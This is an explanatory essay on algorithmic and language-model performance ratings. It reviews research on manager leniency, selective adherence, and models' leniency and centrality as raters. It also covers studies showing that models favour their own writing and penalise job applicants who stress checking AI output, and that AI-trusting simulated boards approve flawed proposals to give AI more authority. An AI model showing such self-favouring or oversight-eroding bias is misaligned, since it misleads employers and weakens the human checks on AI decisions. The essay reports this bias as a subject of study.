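|---|---|---|
| What was worth knowing | A customer's plans, needs and people | Patterns in past data |
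| How people found it out | Personal contact over several years | Predictions from a model |
| Whose judgement counted | The account manager's | The data scientists', through their models |

The account managers and analysts were both trying to predict what a customer would buy, but they disagreed about what counted as a good reason for a prediction. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *Data analytics* (2016), Pachidi explains that account managers apply their experience intuitively and consider the consequences of each choice, while analysts work entirely from data. For example, a model might correctly predict that a customer needs a new phone system, but the account manager might know that the customer is furious about a bill and that a sales call this week would go badly. A good sales department would want both pieces of information. However, *Addressing the knowledge gap between business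 managers and data scientists* (Pachidi and Huysman, 2024) reports that the two groups never managed to combine their ways of working.

### How pretending helped the models win

The account managers said they were using the algorithms but mostly carried on as before. Pachidi thinks this is common when a new system arrives, because people have no time to question it or do not want to look like bad colleagues. Researchers had generally seen such pretence as a safety valve that lets people keep their own way of working.

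At this company it had the opposite result. The data scientists hid how little the account managers used the algorithms and declared the new approach a great success. Management heard from both sides that the algorithms were working, so it introduced them fully, and the account managers eventually lost their jobs.

The sales staff were already used to telling management what it wanted to hear. Pachidi's doctoral thesis, *Crunching the numbers* (2016), examines both the adoption of the algorithms and the staff's use of the customer database. The company required a lead for every type of product with every customer, and a report listed any gaps as "white spots". An account manager who knew that a customer would never buy a product could remove the white spot by entering a fake lead worth one euro.

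Account managers hid large deals too, because a big number in the database brought phone calls from managers and from specialists hoping for a share of the bonus. One described entering a lead worth a million as 100,000. The database counted a lead at 40% of its expected value, so this deal would have added 40,000 to the forecast instead of 400,000. Some account managers kept accurate records in their own spreadsheets. A manager in the sales intelligence team told Pachidi and colleagues that salespeople and their direct managers discussed the real figures with each other but gave headquarters different ones.

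These tricks protected an account manager's freedom week to week, much as the warehouse workers' tricks protected their rates. But they also kept management from learning what was wrong with the rule, because a one-euro lead looks like compliance. A white spot with a written explanation would have shown that the company was asking staff to sell products some customers did not want.

One company's experience cannot show that open resistance would have saved the jobs. Management might have dismissed the account managers sooner if they had refused, and redundancies usually have several causes. There is stronger evidence about how management reached its decision. The researchers warn of managers making radical changes "without any real evidence" that the new methods work better than the old ones. The company could have got such evidence fairly cheaply, for example by letting the models choose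 the customers for half the sales teams for six months and comparing their revenue with that of the other half.

### Accepting high scores and ignoring low ones

Managers who review staff usually keep more discretion than the account managers did, because they can accept or disregard a score. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys tested how managers use that freedom in an experiment published in The Accounting Review in 2026 and summarised in UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* They asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee using an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. They randomly varied whether the algorithm recommended a high or a low rating. They also varied whether the managers could change nothing, the final score, or how the algorithm calculated it.

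About 60% of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating, but only about 42% did when it recommended a low one. Their reluctance was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee, and they did not seem to think the algorithm was technically flawed.

Accepting an algorithm's high ratings more often than its low ones is a form of leniency, the tendency to score people too generously. It can arise even if managers' own ratings are not inflated. Suppose an algorithm rates 200 employees on a scale from 1 to 5, giving half of them a 4 and half a 2, for an average of 3. Managers accept 60 of the high ratings and 42 of the low ones, and replace the rest with a neutral 3. The average for the high group falls to 3.6, the average for the low group rises to 2.58, and the overall average rises to 3.09. If managers had accepted 60% of both kinds, the overall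 average would have stayed at 3. The company would see that managers accepted about half of the algorithm's ratings, but might not notice that they accepted more of the high ones.

Employers often try to win managers over by letting them adjust the final score. In the experiment, this did not make managers more willing to use a low rating. Humphreys and her colleagues think this is because a manager who dislikes a result wants to know where it came from, and being allowed to change the number does not help her find out.

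Letting managers change the calculation worked much better. Those who could change the weights on different parts of the customer feedback used the low rating 63% of the time, about as often as managers used a high one. They were more willing to use it because they felt they understood how the algorithm reached it. Neither the time they spent experimenting with the weights nor a general sense of autonomy made a difference. Managers who received a high rating used it about equally often regardless of what they could adjust.

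UNSW Business School presents this as a fix for leniency, but the experiment measured whether managers used the algorithm, and a manager can use it and still be lenient by changing the weights. Employee B in the earlier example fails when speed has most of the weight but passes when speed and care count equally. A manager who wants to spare B an awkward conversation can decide that care matters more than she first thought. If she does this for B alone, B's score is no longer comparable with anyone else's. An employer could keep most of the benefit by letting managers try out different weights and then fixing one set for everybody in the same job.

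Leniency can also hurt the employee it is meant to spare. Humphreys points out that when managers gloss over poor work, employees don't get help to improve and may learn of the problem only when a new manager arrives.

### When the score fits a stereotype

The managers in that experiment were too ready to reject a low score. Managers can also accept a wrong score too easily, and may do so more for some employees than others. A study described by VU Amsterdam found evidence of "selective adherence", in which decision-makers defer more to an algorithm's recommendation when it matches a common stereotype. The researchers warn that this compounds bias against people who are already marginalised.

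Selective adherence can produce unequal results even when the software treats two groups alike. Suppose an AI system wrongly gives low marks for technical skill to ten older employees and ten younger ones. Their manager half believes that older people are bad with computers. The low marks for younger staff surprise her, so she looks into them and corrects five. The marks for older staff seem plausible to her, and she corrects only two. Eight older employees and five younger ones still have undeserved low marks. A test of the software alone would find no difference between the groups, and a record of the manager's decisions would show that she corrected errors in both.

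If managers reject low scores to protect a relationship, employees they know and like will benefit most. If managers also trust low scores that confirm a stereotype, the employees whose scores most need checking are less likely to have them checked. Neither study tested the two effects together, but the possibility is a good reason not to assume that adding a human reviewer makes a score fairer.

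### Why some employees would choose the software

Some employees have good reason to want their managers to have less discretion. In *Employee Preferences for Human-driven versus Artificial Intelligence-driven Performance Evaluation Systems*, Bol, Brown and LaViers (2021) ran two experiments to find out who these employees are. They start from research by Newman and colleagues, which found that people considered AI evaluations less fair than human ones, even when both reached the same result. People worried that AI would look only at the figures and ignore circumstances such as a sick colleague or a collapsing market.

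Bol and her co-authors add that a manager can take too much into account. A manager who knows that an employee had to cover for a colleague also knows the employee's sex, race and sense of humor. An employee who expects to be judged on those traits may gladly give up having their circumstances considered.

The researchers recruited Americans who do paid tasks online and asked them to imagine a job selling robots and training the customers who bought them, with a monthly bonus that depended on their evaluation. The company was opening a new division, and staff were voting on whether a human or an AI system should evaluate them there. The participants learned that both kinds of evaluation had been equally successful in other departments. They voted on a scale from 1, a strong preference for humans, to 5, a strong preference for AI.

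In the first experiment, with 124 usable responses, half of the participants read that business conditions were stable and half read that the pandemic had disrupted them. The average vote was 2.93 in the stable group, close to no preference, and 2.43 in the disrupted group. Reading about disruption made people more worried that AI would misjudge their circumstances, but it did not clearly change their worries about a human manager.

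The researchers also asked participants whether they had experienced discrimination at work, and 32% agreed at least somewhat. The more strongly people agreed, the more they leaned towards AI. The second experiment, with 155 participants, found the same pattern. It asked some people to imagine working from home and others to imagine sharing an office with their manager. Past discrimination clearly affected the votes of people who imagined working from home, but had no significant effect in the office group. The researchers had predicted this difference, on the theory that regular contact between people from different groups reduces prejudice.

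Participants who scored in the lower half of a social intelligence test also favoured AI more. Their average vote was 3.37, on the AI side of the scale, compared with 2.44 for those in the upper half. The difference came mainly from people who imagined a shared office, where charm has more chance to work. Confident talkers may prefer a human manager because charm can sway one, which may also be why quieter colleagues distrust human managers.

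The participants were voting about an imaginary job. They already worked online, so they may trust technology more than most employees do. The researchers could not assign anyone a history of discrimination, and people who report one may differ from others in ways that also affect their votes. The experiment also assumed that the AI worked well. Joe Burke, whose research on the subject appears on a blog of Indiana University's Kelley School of Business, notes a similar limit in his own work. He and his colleagues found that employees generally believe AI is less biased, but they did not study how biased the systems actually are. An employee who chooses AI to escape a prejudiced manager could be scored by a model trained on that manager's old reviews.

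People may also react differently when the feedback is real. *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* describes a field experiment in which telling employees their feedback came from AI had a negative effect, though a weaker one on longer-serving staff.

Even so, Bol and her co-authors make a strong case that a manager's discretion doesn't protect everyone. It protects employees whose manager understands their circumstances and means well. Others may be better off with a fixed rule, if someone has checked the rule and they can challenge mistakes.

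### What a human decision requires

Employers often answer worries about software by promising that a human makes the final decision, and European law gives some people a right to human review. The promise means little if the human approves every score the software produces. To make a real decision, a manager needs enough time to look at the work, enough information to judge the score, and the authority to overrule it.

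Managers may not have time to check a score, because saving time is a main reason employers buy the software. Bol and colleagues cite a consultancy's estimate that a manager spends an average of 200 hours a year on reviews. For a manager with ten staff, that is 20 hours each. If her employer expects software to save 180 of the 200 hours, she has two hours per person to check the score, read some of the work, write the review and discuss it. Korn Ferry's *Is AI Mucking Up Performance Reviews?* reports experts' concern that managers, already overstretched because companies have cut middle management, may not check what the AI prepares or notice what it leaves out. Korn Ferry, a consultancy, gives no figures on how often this happens, but with so little time per person it is likely wherever an employer has already put the saved hours to other use.

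A manager also needs to know what the score covers and to see some of the work behind it. She could learn from an explanation of the weights that customer feedback counts for half of the score, but not that the three worst comments came from one customer whose delivery was late for reasons the employee could not control. The managers in Lin's experiment became more willing to use a low score when they felt they understood it, which is helpful only if the score is right. An employer could test whether its managers understand the scores by including a few it knows to be wrong and seeing who notices. It could also have managers record their own rating before they see the software's, so that they have an opinion to compare it with.

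A manager's authority depends on what happens when she disagrees with a score. Many systems formally let her overrule it, but if she has to write a justification only when she does, accepting the score is quicker. It is also safer, because her own boss may later ask her to defend her judgement against the software's number. An employer that wants managers to decide for themselves would ask for a short reason in both cases and would not count disagreements against them.

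Employers also need to record when managers depart from the score. Humphreys recommends looking for patterns in how managers override an algorithm. If they almost never do, either the scores are excellent or nobody is checking them, and checking a sample of the work would show which. If they override mainly low scores, leniency is a likely cause, although the software may also be too harsh. Language models can be lenient raters too, so high scores that everyone accepts also need checking.

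The account managers at the telecoms company had time with their customers, knew them well and were free, for a while, to ignore the algorithms, but they hid their disagreement. If they had recorded each prediction they rejected, their reason and what the customer later bought, management could have compared their judgement with the model's before deciding which to keep.

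## What language models do when asked to rate performance

The managers in Lin's experiment often ignored an algorithm's recommendation to give a low rating. A language model may recommend very few low ratings. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) gave three rating tasks to GPT-5-mini, a small and inexpensive OpenAI model. The first task offered almost no objective evidence, the second offered some, and the third had a right answer.

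Rilke and Sliwka looked for two well-known habits of human raters, leniency and centrality (the tendency to crowd scores around the middle of the scale). They collected ten sets of staff ratings from earlier research, all on five-point scales. In every set, managers gave the lowest grade to at most 2% of people.

### Chief executives

For the first task, the model rated the 2024 performance of the chief executive of each company in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms. The prompt named the executive and the company and set out a scale from 1, "unsatisfactory", to 5, "outstanding". It included no profits, share prices or other results, so the model could draw only on what it had learned in training. In a second version, the researchers replaced the labels with instructions to give a 5 to executives in the top 20%, a 4 to those in the next 20%, and so on down to a 1 for the bottom 20%.

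The table shows the model's ratings next to those a multinational firm gave its 2,540 managers in the US. The firm's ratings are one of the ten sets that Rilke and Sliwka collected.

| Who received the ratings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managers at the multinational, rated by people | 0.0% | 1.5% | 64.0% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Chief executives, rated by the model with labels | 0.0% | 0.4% | 60.6% | 36.8% | 2.2% |
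| Chief executives, rated by the model with fifths | 0.2% | 3.4% | 49.3% | 33.6% | 13.5% |

The first two rows are nearly the same. That is partly chance, because companies grade very differently. One firm in the collection gave its top grade to 32% of staff and another to 0.3%. The model's marks on the labelled scale are also hard to call wrong, since nobody has defined what "meets expectations" means for a chief executive. But fifths have a correct distribution, and the model missed it badly, placing one executive in the bottom fifth instead of about a hundred. The average mark rose from 3.41 to 3.57, even further from the correct average of 3.

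Some of the crowding in the middle could be a sensible response to ignorance. A rater who knows nothing about an executive and guesses 3 will be off by 1.2 grades on average, while one who guesses 1 or 5 will be off by 2. But ignorance does not explain why the model put 47% of executives in the top two fifths and under 4% in the bottom two.

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model picked up this habit from its training text, because people who write reviews or discuss business leaders tend to be positive and avoid very harsh judgements. They did not test this explanation. Developers later adjust models towards answers that people prefer, which could have the same effect. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which other language models also showed centrality, avoiding both ends of a scale.

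Rating executives in groups of three or five helped only a little. The model spread its marks more widely, but mostly upwards. When it rated five at a time using fifths, it still put only 0.8% of executives, about four people, in the bottom fifth.

### Job applications of known quality

To check whether individual marks were wrong, the researchers needed work of known quality. They had GPT-5-mini write applications of under 200 words for three entry-level jobs, in business analysis, engineering and software development. They randomly assigned each application a quality level, such as the bottom 20%, and told the model to write to that level. A separate instance of the model then rated the applications without seeing the assigned levels.

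When the model rated one application at a time on the labelled scale, it mostly gave applications in the worst group a 2 or 3 and those in the next-worst group a 3 or 4. It rated good applications more accurately. An employer using these marks would find strong applicants fairly reliably but would have trouble telling weak ones from average ones.

Grouping worked much better with applications than it had with chief executives. When the model rated five applications together using fifths, it gave each grade to about 20% of applications. On the labelled scale, its average error fell from 0.75 of a grade for single applications to 0.51 for groups of five.

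The fifths made the spread of marks look right, but the model placed individual applicants no more accurately than it did with the labels. In groups of five, the average error was 0.53 of a grade with fifths and 0.51 with labels. An employer who checked only the spread would wrongly think the new scale had fixed the ratings.

Rilke and Sliwka advise employers to have models rate people in batches, but a person's mark then depends on who else is in the batch. Suppose a rater gives each mark from 1 to 5 once in every batch of five. Across the whole company, exactly 20% of people get each mark. But if the batches are random, about 33% of them (0.8⁵) contain nobody from the company's bottom fifth, and somebody in each of those batches gets an undeserved 1. Batching improved accuracy in the experiment, so the benefit of comparison seems to have outweighed this problem there. An employer could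 reduce the problem by putting each person in several random batches and averaging the marks. Batching people by team would be riskier, because the weakest member of an excellent team might look like a poor worker.

The same model wrote and rated the applications in this experiment, so their "known" quality is also the model's own idea of quality. The top-level application that Rilke and Sliwka print mentions a place in the top 10% of the class, five software tools and a gain of up to 15% in forecast accuracy. In the bottom-level one, the applicant admits to little experience, mentions using Excel "a bit" and offers to work long hours. Most recruiters would probably also rank the first higher. But applications written by the model cannot show how it would treat a strong applicant who writes modestly, and any preferences it has about style and attitude would be counted as accuracy.

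### A typing task with a right answer

The third task used a standard that did not come from a model. In *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*, Kusterer and Sliwka (2023) paid 780 people online to type text from hard-to-read images. Each worker saw ten pages of ten images and had 17 to 25 seconds per page. Other participants acted as supervisors and rated one worker each. In the part of the experiment that Rilke and Sliwka reused, supervisors saw their worker's result on one randomly chosen page but not the time limit for that page. They also knew that workers typed 42.5% of images correctly on average, and how widely workers varied.

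Rilke and Sliwka gave the model the same kind of information about 260 of these workers, one at a time. With the labelled scale, it put 56.5% of them in the middle grade. It had the average and the spread, but no definition of how far from average a worker had to be to exceed or fall short of expectations. With fifths, it put between 16% and 22% of workers in each grade, and leniency and centrality disappeared. The fifths gave the model a standard it could apply, but they also guarantee that some workers get the lowest grade even if everyone types well, which an employer may not want.

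The researchers then asked for what the human supervisors had estimated, the percentage of images the worker typed correctly across all ten pages. The best estimate is not simply the result on the page. A worker with 3 correct out of 10 may have had a short time limit or bad luck, so the estimate should lie between 30 and the general average:

estimate = average + w × (page result − average)

The weight w depends on how reliable the sample is. In Kusterer and Sliwka's model, w = kV / (kV + N), where k is the number of pages the supervisor sees, V is the variance in workers' true performance, and N is the variance that luck and time limits add to a single page. GPT-5-mini's ratings imply a weight of 0.525, very close to the best value for these data. For the worker with 30% correct, this weight gives 42.5 − 0.525 × 12.5, or about 36.

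Even the best estimate from one page, whether made by a human or a machine, is very uncertain. Workers' performance had a standard deviation of 15.5 points, so by the same formula the true figure would be within about 11 points of the estimate only two-thirds of the time. Seeing four pages would raise the weight to about 0.82 and cut that margin to about 7 points.

The model applied its rule so consistently that the page result accounted for 99% of the differences between its ratings. Human supervisors also used the page sensibly on average, but two who saw the same result could give very different ratings. After allowing for the noise in each page, Rilke and Sliwka found that the model's ratings were closer to the truth than the supervisors' by about 9 points out of 100. The gap grew to nearly 13 points when the rating determined the worker's pay.

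### When the rating sets someone's pay

Half of these supervisors learned that the worker would receive $1 plus $2 times the rating divided by 100, while the other half learned of no link between the rating and pay. Rilke and Sliwka ran the model with and without the sentence about pay.

In the regressions, the average human rating was 18.3 plus 0.573 times the percentage the worker got correct on the page, plus another 9.7 points if pay depended on the rating. The model's rating was 20.2 plus 0.525 times the same percentage, and mentioning pay made no measurable difference. For a worker with 30% correct, the equations give a human rating of about 35.5 without pay at stake and 45.2 with it, and a model rating of about 36 in both cases.

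| Rater | Rating when pay is fixed | Rating when pay depends on it | Worker's pay in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 36 | 36 | $1.72 |
| Average human supervisor | 35 | 45 | $1.90 |

The average human pays the worker about 19 cents, or 11%, more. This could be a mistake or a judgement about what the worker deserved.

In Kusterer and Sliwka's study, supervisors' ratings averaged 43.2 when pay was fixed, for workers whose true average was 42.6. When pay depended on the rating, they averaged 51.5 for workers whose true average was 42.8. Supervisors could rate accurately on average when pay was fixed, so they probably knew they were inflating ratings when pay depended on them.

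There is a reasonable case for what they did. The work was dull, and the money came from the researchers, so no other worker was worse off. A supervisor who thought $1.72 was unfairly low pay for 11 minutes of typing blurred text could act on that view only through the rating.

But the task was to give the percentage of images typed correctly, and 45 is the wrong answer. The generosity also made the ratings less useful for other purposes. If every supervisor had added ten points, an employer could have subtracted them. But supervisors probably added different amounts, because their ratings explained 18% of the variation in true performance when pay was fixed and only 7.5% when it was not. An employer who used the second set of ratings to decide promotions would make more mistakes. A worker's pay would also depend partly on which supervisor rated her.

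The supervisors don't seem to have held this value firmly, either. When Kusterer and Sliwka paid other supervisors for accuracy, about two-thirds of the extra generosity disappeared. Under their formula, inflating a rating by ten points cost a supervisor about 4 cents and gave the worker 20 cents. The money may not have been the only motive, since some supervisors may have taken the payment as a sign of what the researchers wanted. The researchers measured how much supervisors cared about others by having them divide money with a worker. When pay was at stake, the more generous supervisors showed no sign of inflating ratings more than the rest. They spent longer on the rating and were more accurate.

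The supervisors used one number to judge both how well a person typed and how much she should get. An employer could separate the two by keeping the accurate ratings and raising the fixed payment from $1 to about $1.19. Every worker would then get roughly the extra money that the average supervisor's generosity had provided, whoever rated them. But if an employer replaces the supervisors with a model and keeps the same formula, workers like the one in the example lose 19 cents, even though no one decided to cut their pay.

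*Judge AI* (2026) describes experiments in which professional judges tended to favour a sympathetic defendant, even though sympathy was legally irrelevant. An older version of ChatGPT decided more like law students, who were more likely to follow precedent. Whether people see this as a strength or a flaw in the model will depend on whether they want judges to apply the law or temper it.

Other research on whether consequences sway language models is mixed. *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) found that emotional details barely changed models' decisions in lending, medical triage and academic appeals. In *Context Over Content* (2026), models judging other models' answers became more lenient when told of the consequences. An employer can check its own system by having it rate the same work with and without a sentence about pay or dismissal.

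### What agreement with experts establishes

Most office work has no measure like the percentage of images typed correctly, so researchers often compare a model's ratings with those of experts. *From Text to Insight* (Li, Zhou and Xu, 2026, *Personnel Psychology*) did this in two studies, using 744 pieces of written, knowledge-based work. It compared GPT-4, GPT-5, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek v3 with human raters, using the consensus of outside experts as the benchmark for both.

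The best model's scores had a correlation of 0.62 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.50 for the combined ratings of the human raters, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. This means the model's scores shared 38% of their variation with the experts' scores, and the human raters' scores shared 25%. The models were also more consistent than people. The newer models showed little halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the scores for others, while GPT-4 showed more of it.

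This is good evidence that a model can rank written work roughly as experts would, and do it better than a group of other people. It supports using models to supplement human ratings, as Li and his co-authors recommend. But a correlation of 0.62 is compatible with many disagreements about individual pieces, and an employer can't use it to judge whether the scores are too high, too low or too close together.

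Suppose experts rate five employees 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a model rates the same employees 3, 3.25, 3.5, 3.75 and 4. The two sets of ratings correlate perfectly, but if the pass mark is 3, the experts fail two people and the model fails nobody. A model could therefore show all the leniency and centrality that Rilke and Sliwka found without lowering the correlation.

Models with similar correlations to human marks can differ greatly in harshness. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each model's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most generous models differed by an average of 219 points on the same essays. Although the study used students' essays rather than employees' work, an employer choosing between two models with similar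 correlations could face the same problem, and the choice might determine how many people fail.

Upgrading a model can have a similar effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and severity changed in every pair, by up to 133 points. If an employer switched models between two annual reviews, a change of that size could look like a sudden decline or improvement in the whole workforce. Averaging several scores from one model for the same essay does not help, because it makes the score more stable but not more accurate.

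Comparing the model's marks with human ones helped. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to correct most of the error that such a comparison can remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a pass mark fell from 56% to 10%. Re-marking the same 20 essays after each change of model caught four of the five shifts. An employer can also put human marks in the prompt. One prompt in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) gives the model several real responses to a workplace task, each with a manager's rating, before it rates a new set together. Either approach makes the managers' marks the standard, so a model calibrated well to lenient managers will also be lenient.

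A model can also agree with people for partly the wrong reasons. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) illustrates this with simulated ratings of short written requests, in which the model favours longer answers more than people do. Answer length had a correlation of 0.38 with the human scores and 0.56 with the model's. Five earlier checks of consistency and agreement did not reveal this difference. It appeared only when the researchers tested whether the gap between the model's and human scores grew with length. If used to rate employees' reports, such a model would reward padding even if its overall agreement with managers looked good.

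A model can give a sensible overall score without checking the content. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), researchers planted 145 errors in papers and had two models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, review them. Both gave higher scores than human reviewers and found only a small fraction of the errors. Adding one sentence that told the models to verify what they read roughly doubled the number they found. The mark an employee gets for a report with a wrong figure may therefore depend on whether the prompt includes that sentence.

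Even perfect agreement with experts would only reproduce the experts' standard. Suppose a panel grading memos values thorough analysis, but an employer wants a usable answer quickly. The more closely a model matches the panel, the more consistently it will mark down the memos this employer wants. The employer would do better to have the people who use the memos mark a sample, then compare the model's marks with theirs.

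## How a model's preferences can spread through an organisation

A model that marks memos or CVs may react to opinions that have nothing to do with the quality of the work. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models prefer job applicants who trust AI, and what an organisation full of such people might approve. They use "LLM nepotism" to mean a model's tendency to reward favourable attitudes to AI that don't make someone better at the job. This implicit value judgement could have effects that outlast the hiring decision, because the people a model selects go on to make other decisions.

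### The same CV with four attitudes to AI

The researchers started with a public collection of 2,484 real CVs and kept the 566 that had a self-introduction of 50 to 500 words and did not mention AI. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o write four versions of each introduction, with the same facts and roughly the same length. The trusting version expressed confidence in AI. The sceptical version showed familiarity with AI but stressed checking its output and leaving decisions to people. The neutral version mentioned using AI for tasks such as drafting, without praise or doubt. The fourth version left AI out and emphasised communication and reliability.

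Seven models then acted as recruiters. Models tend to give nearly every real CV a high score, so the researchers had them choose between two versions of the same person's CV. A model may favour whichever CV it reads first, so each one judged every pair in both orders and the researchers averaged the results. They then calculated a score for each type of comparison:

score = (wins − losses) / all comparisons

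A score of 100% means the first version always won, 0% means neither version had an advantage, and a negative score means the second version won more often. Without ties, a score of 80% means the first version won 90 out of 100 comparisons.

| Model | Trusting v neutral | Trusting v no mention | Trusting v sceptical | Neutral v sceptical | No mention v sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 15 | 55 | 51 | 46 | 9 |
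| GPT-4o | 37 | 81 | 81 | 79 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 34 | 55 | 62 | 54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −34 | 51 | 56 | 81 | 58 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 3 | 17 | 42 | 16 | 6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −2 | 33 | 45 | 72 | 62 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 16 | 60 | 53 | 72 | 21 |

The sceptical version lost every type of comparison, whichever model was judging. Explicit trust in AI had a less consistent effect. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version to the neutral one. Gemini 3 Flash clearly preferred the neutral version, although its predecessor had slightly favoured the trusting one. The models mostly favoured people who mentioned AI without expressing doubts about it.

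Some of this preference may be reasonable, since knowing how to use AI helps in many jobs, and Mao and colleagues accept that it is not always unfair. But GPT-4o showed similar preferences for chefs and fitness workers, and the sceptical applicants knew about AI too. The models often justified their choices by calling the other version more "efficient" or "strategic". An employer might agree, or might badly want an accountant who checks what the software produces.

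Real applications differ in more than one paragraph, and applicants' qualifications matter much more than their attitude to AI. When the researchers compared different people in the same occupation, GPT-4o's score for preferring trusting applicants to sceptical ones fell from 81 to 6, which means that a trusting applicant beats a sceptical one about 53 times in 100. The highest score for any model in this comparison was 19.

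### Simulated boards

In the second phase, GPT-4o wrote short business proposals, checked them, prepared a briefing on each and voted as all the members of company boards. About half the proposals were sound. The others were persuasive, but each contained one fatal flaw, such as a breach of regulations or figures that contradicted each other. Some proposed handing executive decisions to AI, and others concerned ordinary operations. Each board had five members who shared one of the four attitudes and decided by majority vote.

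| Board's attitude to AI | Sound proposals approved | All flawed proposals approved | Flawed proposals to hand decisions to AI | Flawed proposals on ordinary operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 97.5% | 86.5% | 100% | 72.2% |
| Neutral | 100% | 77.0% | 94.7% | 58.3% |
| No mention | 97.5% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 47.2% |
| Sceptical | 97.5% | 14.9% | 13.2% | 16.7% |

The sceptical board approved as many sound proposals as the trusting board did, so it was not simply rejecting everything. The trusting board also approved every flawed proposal to give AI more authority. Mao and colleagues therefore warn of a loop in which models select people who trust AI, and those people hand more decisions to models.

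The simulated boards are weak evidence about real directors. GPT-4o played the members from written descriptions, and the sceptical description told it to argue for "manual verification", which should lead a board to catch more flaws. A real director who is enthusiastic about AI may still read a budget carefully. The sample was also small. The percentages fit a pool of 37 flawed proposals, each shown once as AI-written and once as human-written.

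A model's small preference could matter in an organisation that used the model at every stage of hiring and promotion and whose managers went along with its choices. Suppose equal numbers of trusting and sceptical people apply, and GPT-4o's 53-to-47 preference for trusting people determines who is hired. A five-person board drawn at random from those hired would usually include both kinds of people, but the chance of a trusting majority rises from 50% to about 55%. If the same preference also operates at four rounds of promotion, about 64% of the people who reach the top are trusting, and the chance of a trusting majority rises to about 75%.

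### Scoring attitude separately

Mao and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. The simpler one told the model to ignore enthusiasm or scepticism about AI unless it showed competence relevant to the job. The other, which they call "merit-attitude factorization", had the model score skills, impact and professionalism separately and record attitude to AI in a fourth field. Only the average of the first three scores decided the winner. GPT-4o's preferences changed as follows.

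| Comparison | Ordinary prompt | Told to ignore attitude | Attitude scored separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting v neutral | 37 | −42 | −11 |
| Trusting v no mention | 81 | 4 | 14 |
| Trusting v sceptical | 81 | 59 | 54 |
| Neutral v sceptical | 79 | 92 | 78 |
| No mention v sceptical | 13 | 82 | 63 |

Separate scoring removed most of the trusting applicants' advantage over those who did not mention AI, but it left sceptical applicants further behind that group than before. The same thing happened with Gemini 3 Flash, where the sceptical applicants' gap grew from 58 to 80. Mao and colleagues suggest that language about human oversight expresses an attitude but may also be evidence of a useful skill, and that the model discards both when it sets attitude aside.

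An employer that wants staff to check AI output would do better to make checking a scored criterion. Whichever prompt it uses, it should test all the comparisons, because comparing only applicants who trust AI with those who did not mention it would make either remedy appear to have worked.

### Selecting people who write like a model

A model's preference can spread when it affects who gets hired, when employees adapt their work to it, or when many employers use the same model. Most of the evidence on hiring comes from experiments with constructed applications, and the best evidence on adaptation comes from studies of paid online workers. Researchers have measured the effects of employers sharing a vendor in real hiring, but the software was older and did not use language models.

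Models can favour a way of writing as well as an attitude. For *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 human-written CVs from before language models were common and had several models rewrite the opening summary. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable differences in writing quality, the larger models favoured their own summaries by 67 to 82 percentage points. A gap of 82 points means that a model picks its own summary 91 times out of 100. The researchers also compared three of the models with human readers, and these models kept choosing their own summaries even when the readers thought the human version was better.

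In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the screening model to write their summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who wrote their own. The gap was widest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

As more applicants use AI, their choice of model may matter more than whether they use one. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having 11 models write cover letters for 500 pairings of candidates and jobs, and nine models score the letters from 1 to 10. When the evaluators saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most favoured model, scored 0.45 points above average, and those by Llama-3.1-8B, the least favoured, scored 0.53 below. When the evaluators also saw the CV, the biggest advantage fell to 0.12 points.

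Small differences can still decide who makes a shortlist. In the worst case, strong candidates used Llama-3.1-8B, which runs free on a laptop, and weaker ones used DeepSeek V3.2. Random variation in the scores pushed about two of the 25 strong candidates out of the top half, and the difference in writing tools pushed out nearly two more. No one in the study had applied for the job, and the researchers did not check the candidates' quality with human recruiters.

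Pagan and colleagues traced most of the preference to measurable features. The evaluators strongly favoured letters whose content stayed close to the job advertisement, and they also favoured readable prose. An employer may well want both in a communications officer, but in a construction planner's application they mostly show which tool the applicant used.

Some studies have exaggerated how much models favour their own writing in particular. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four earlier studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured effect to the evaluators' uncertainty rather than to favouritism. But the newer *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found an effect that answer quality did not explain. Eight models ranked one another's answers to medical questions, and each placed its own answer higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average.

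Human readers often disagree with these preferences. *LLM-REVal* (2025) examined the 15 pairs of papers in which model reviewers most favoured the model-written paper over the human one. Human annotators preferred the human paper in 57% of their judgements and the model's in 33%. Data from actual peer review suggest that leniency towards weak papers can look like a preference for model-written work. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) found that model-assisted reviews were kinder to model-assisted papers, but the pattern largely disappeared among accepted papers. It came from lower-quality submissions, which model-assisted reviewers treated leniently whether or not a model had helped write them.

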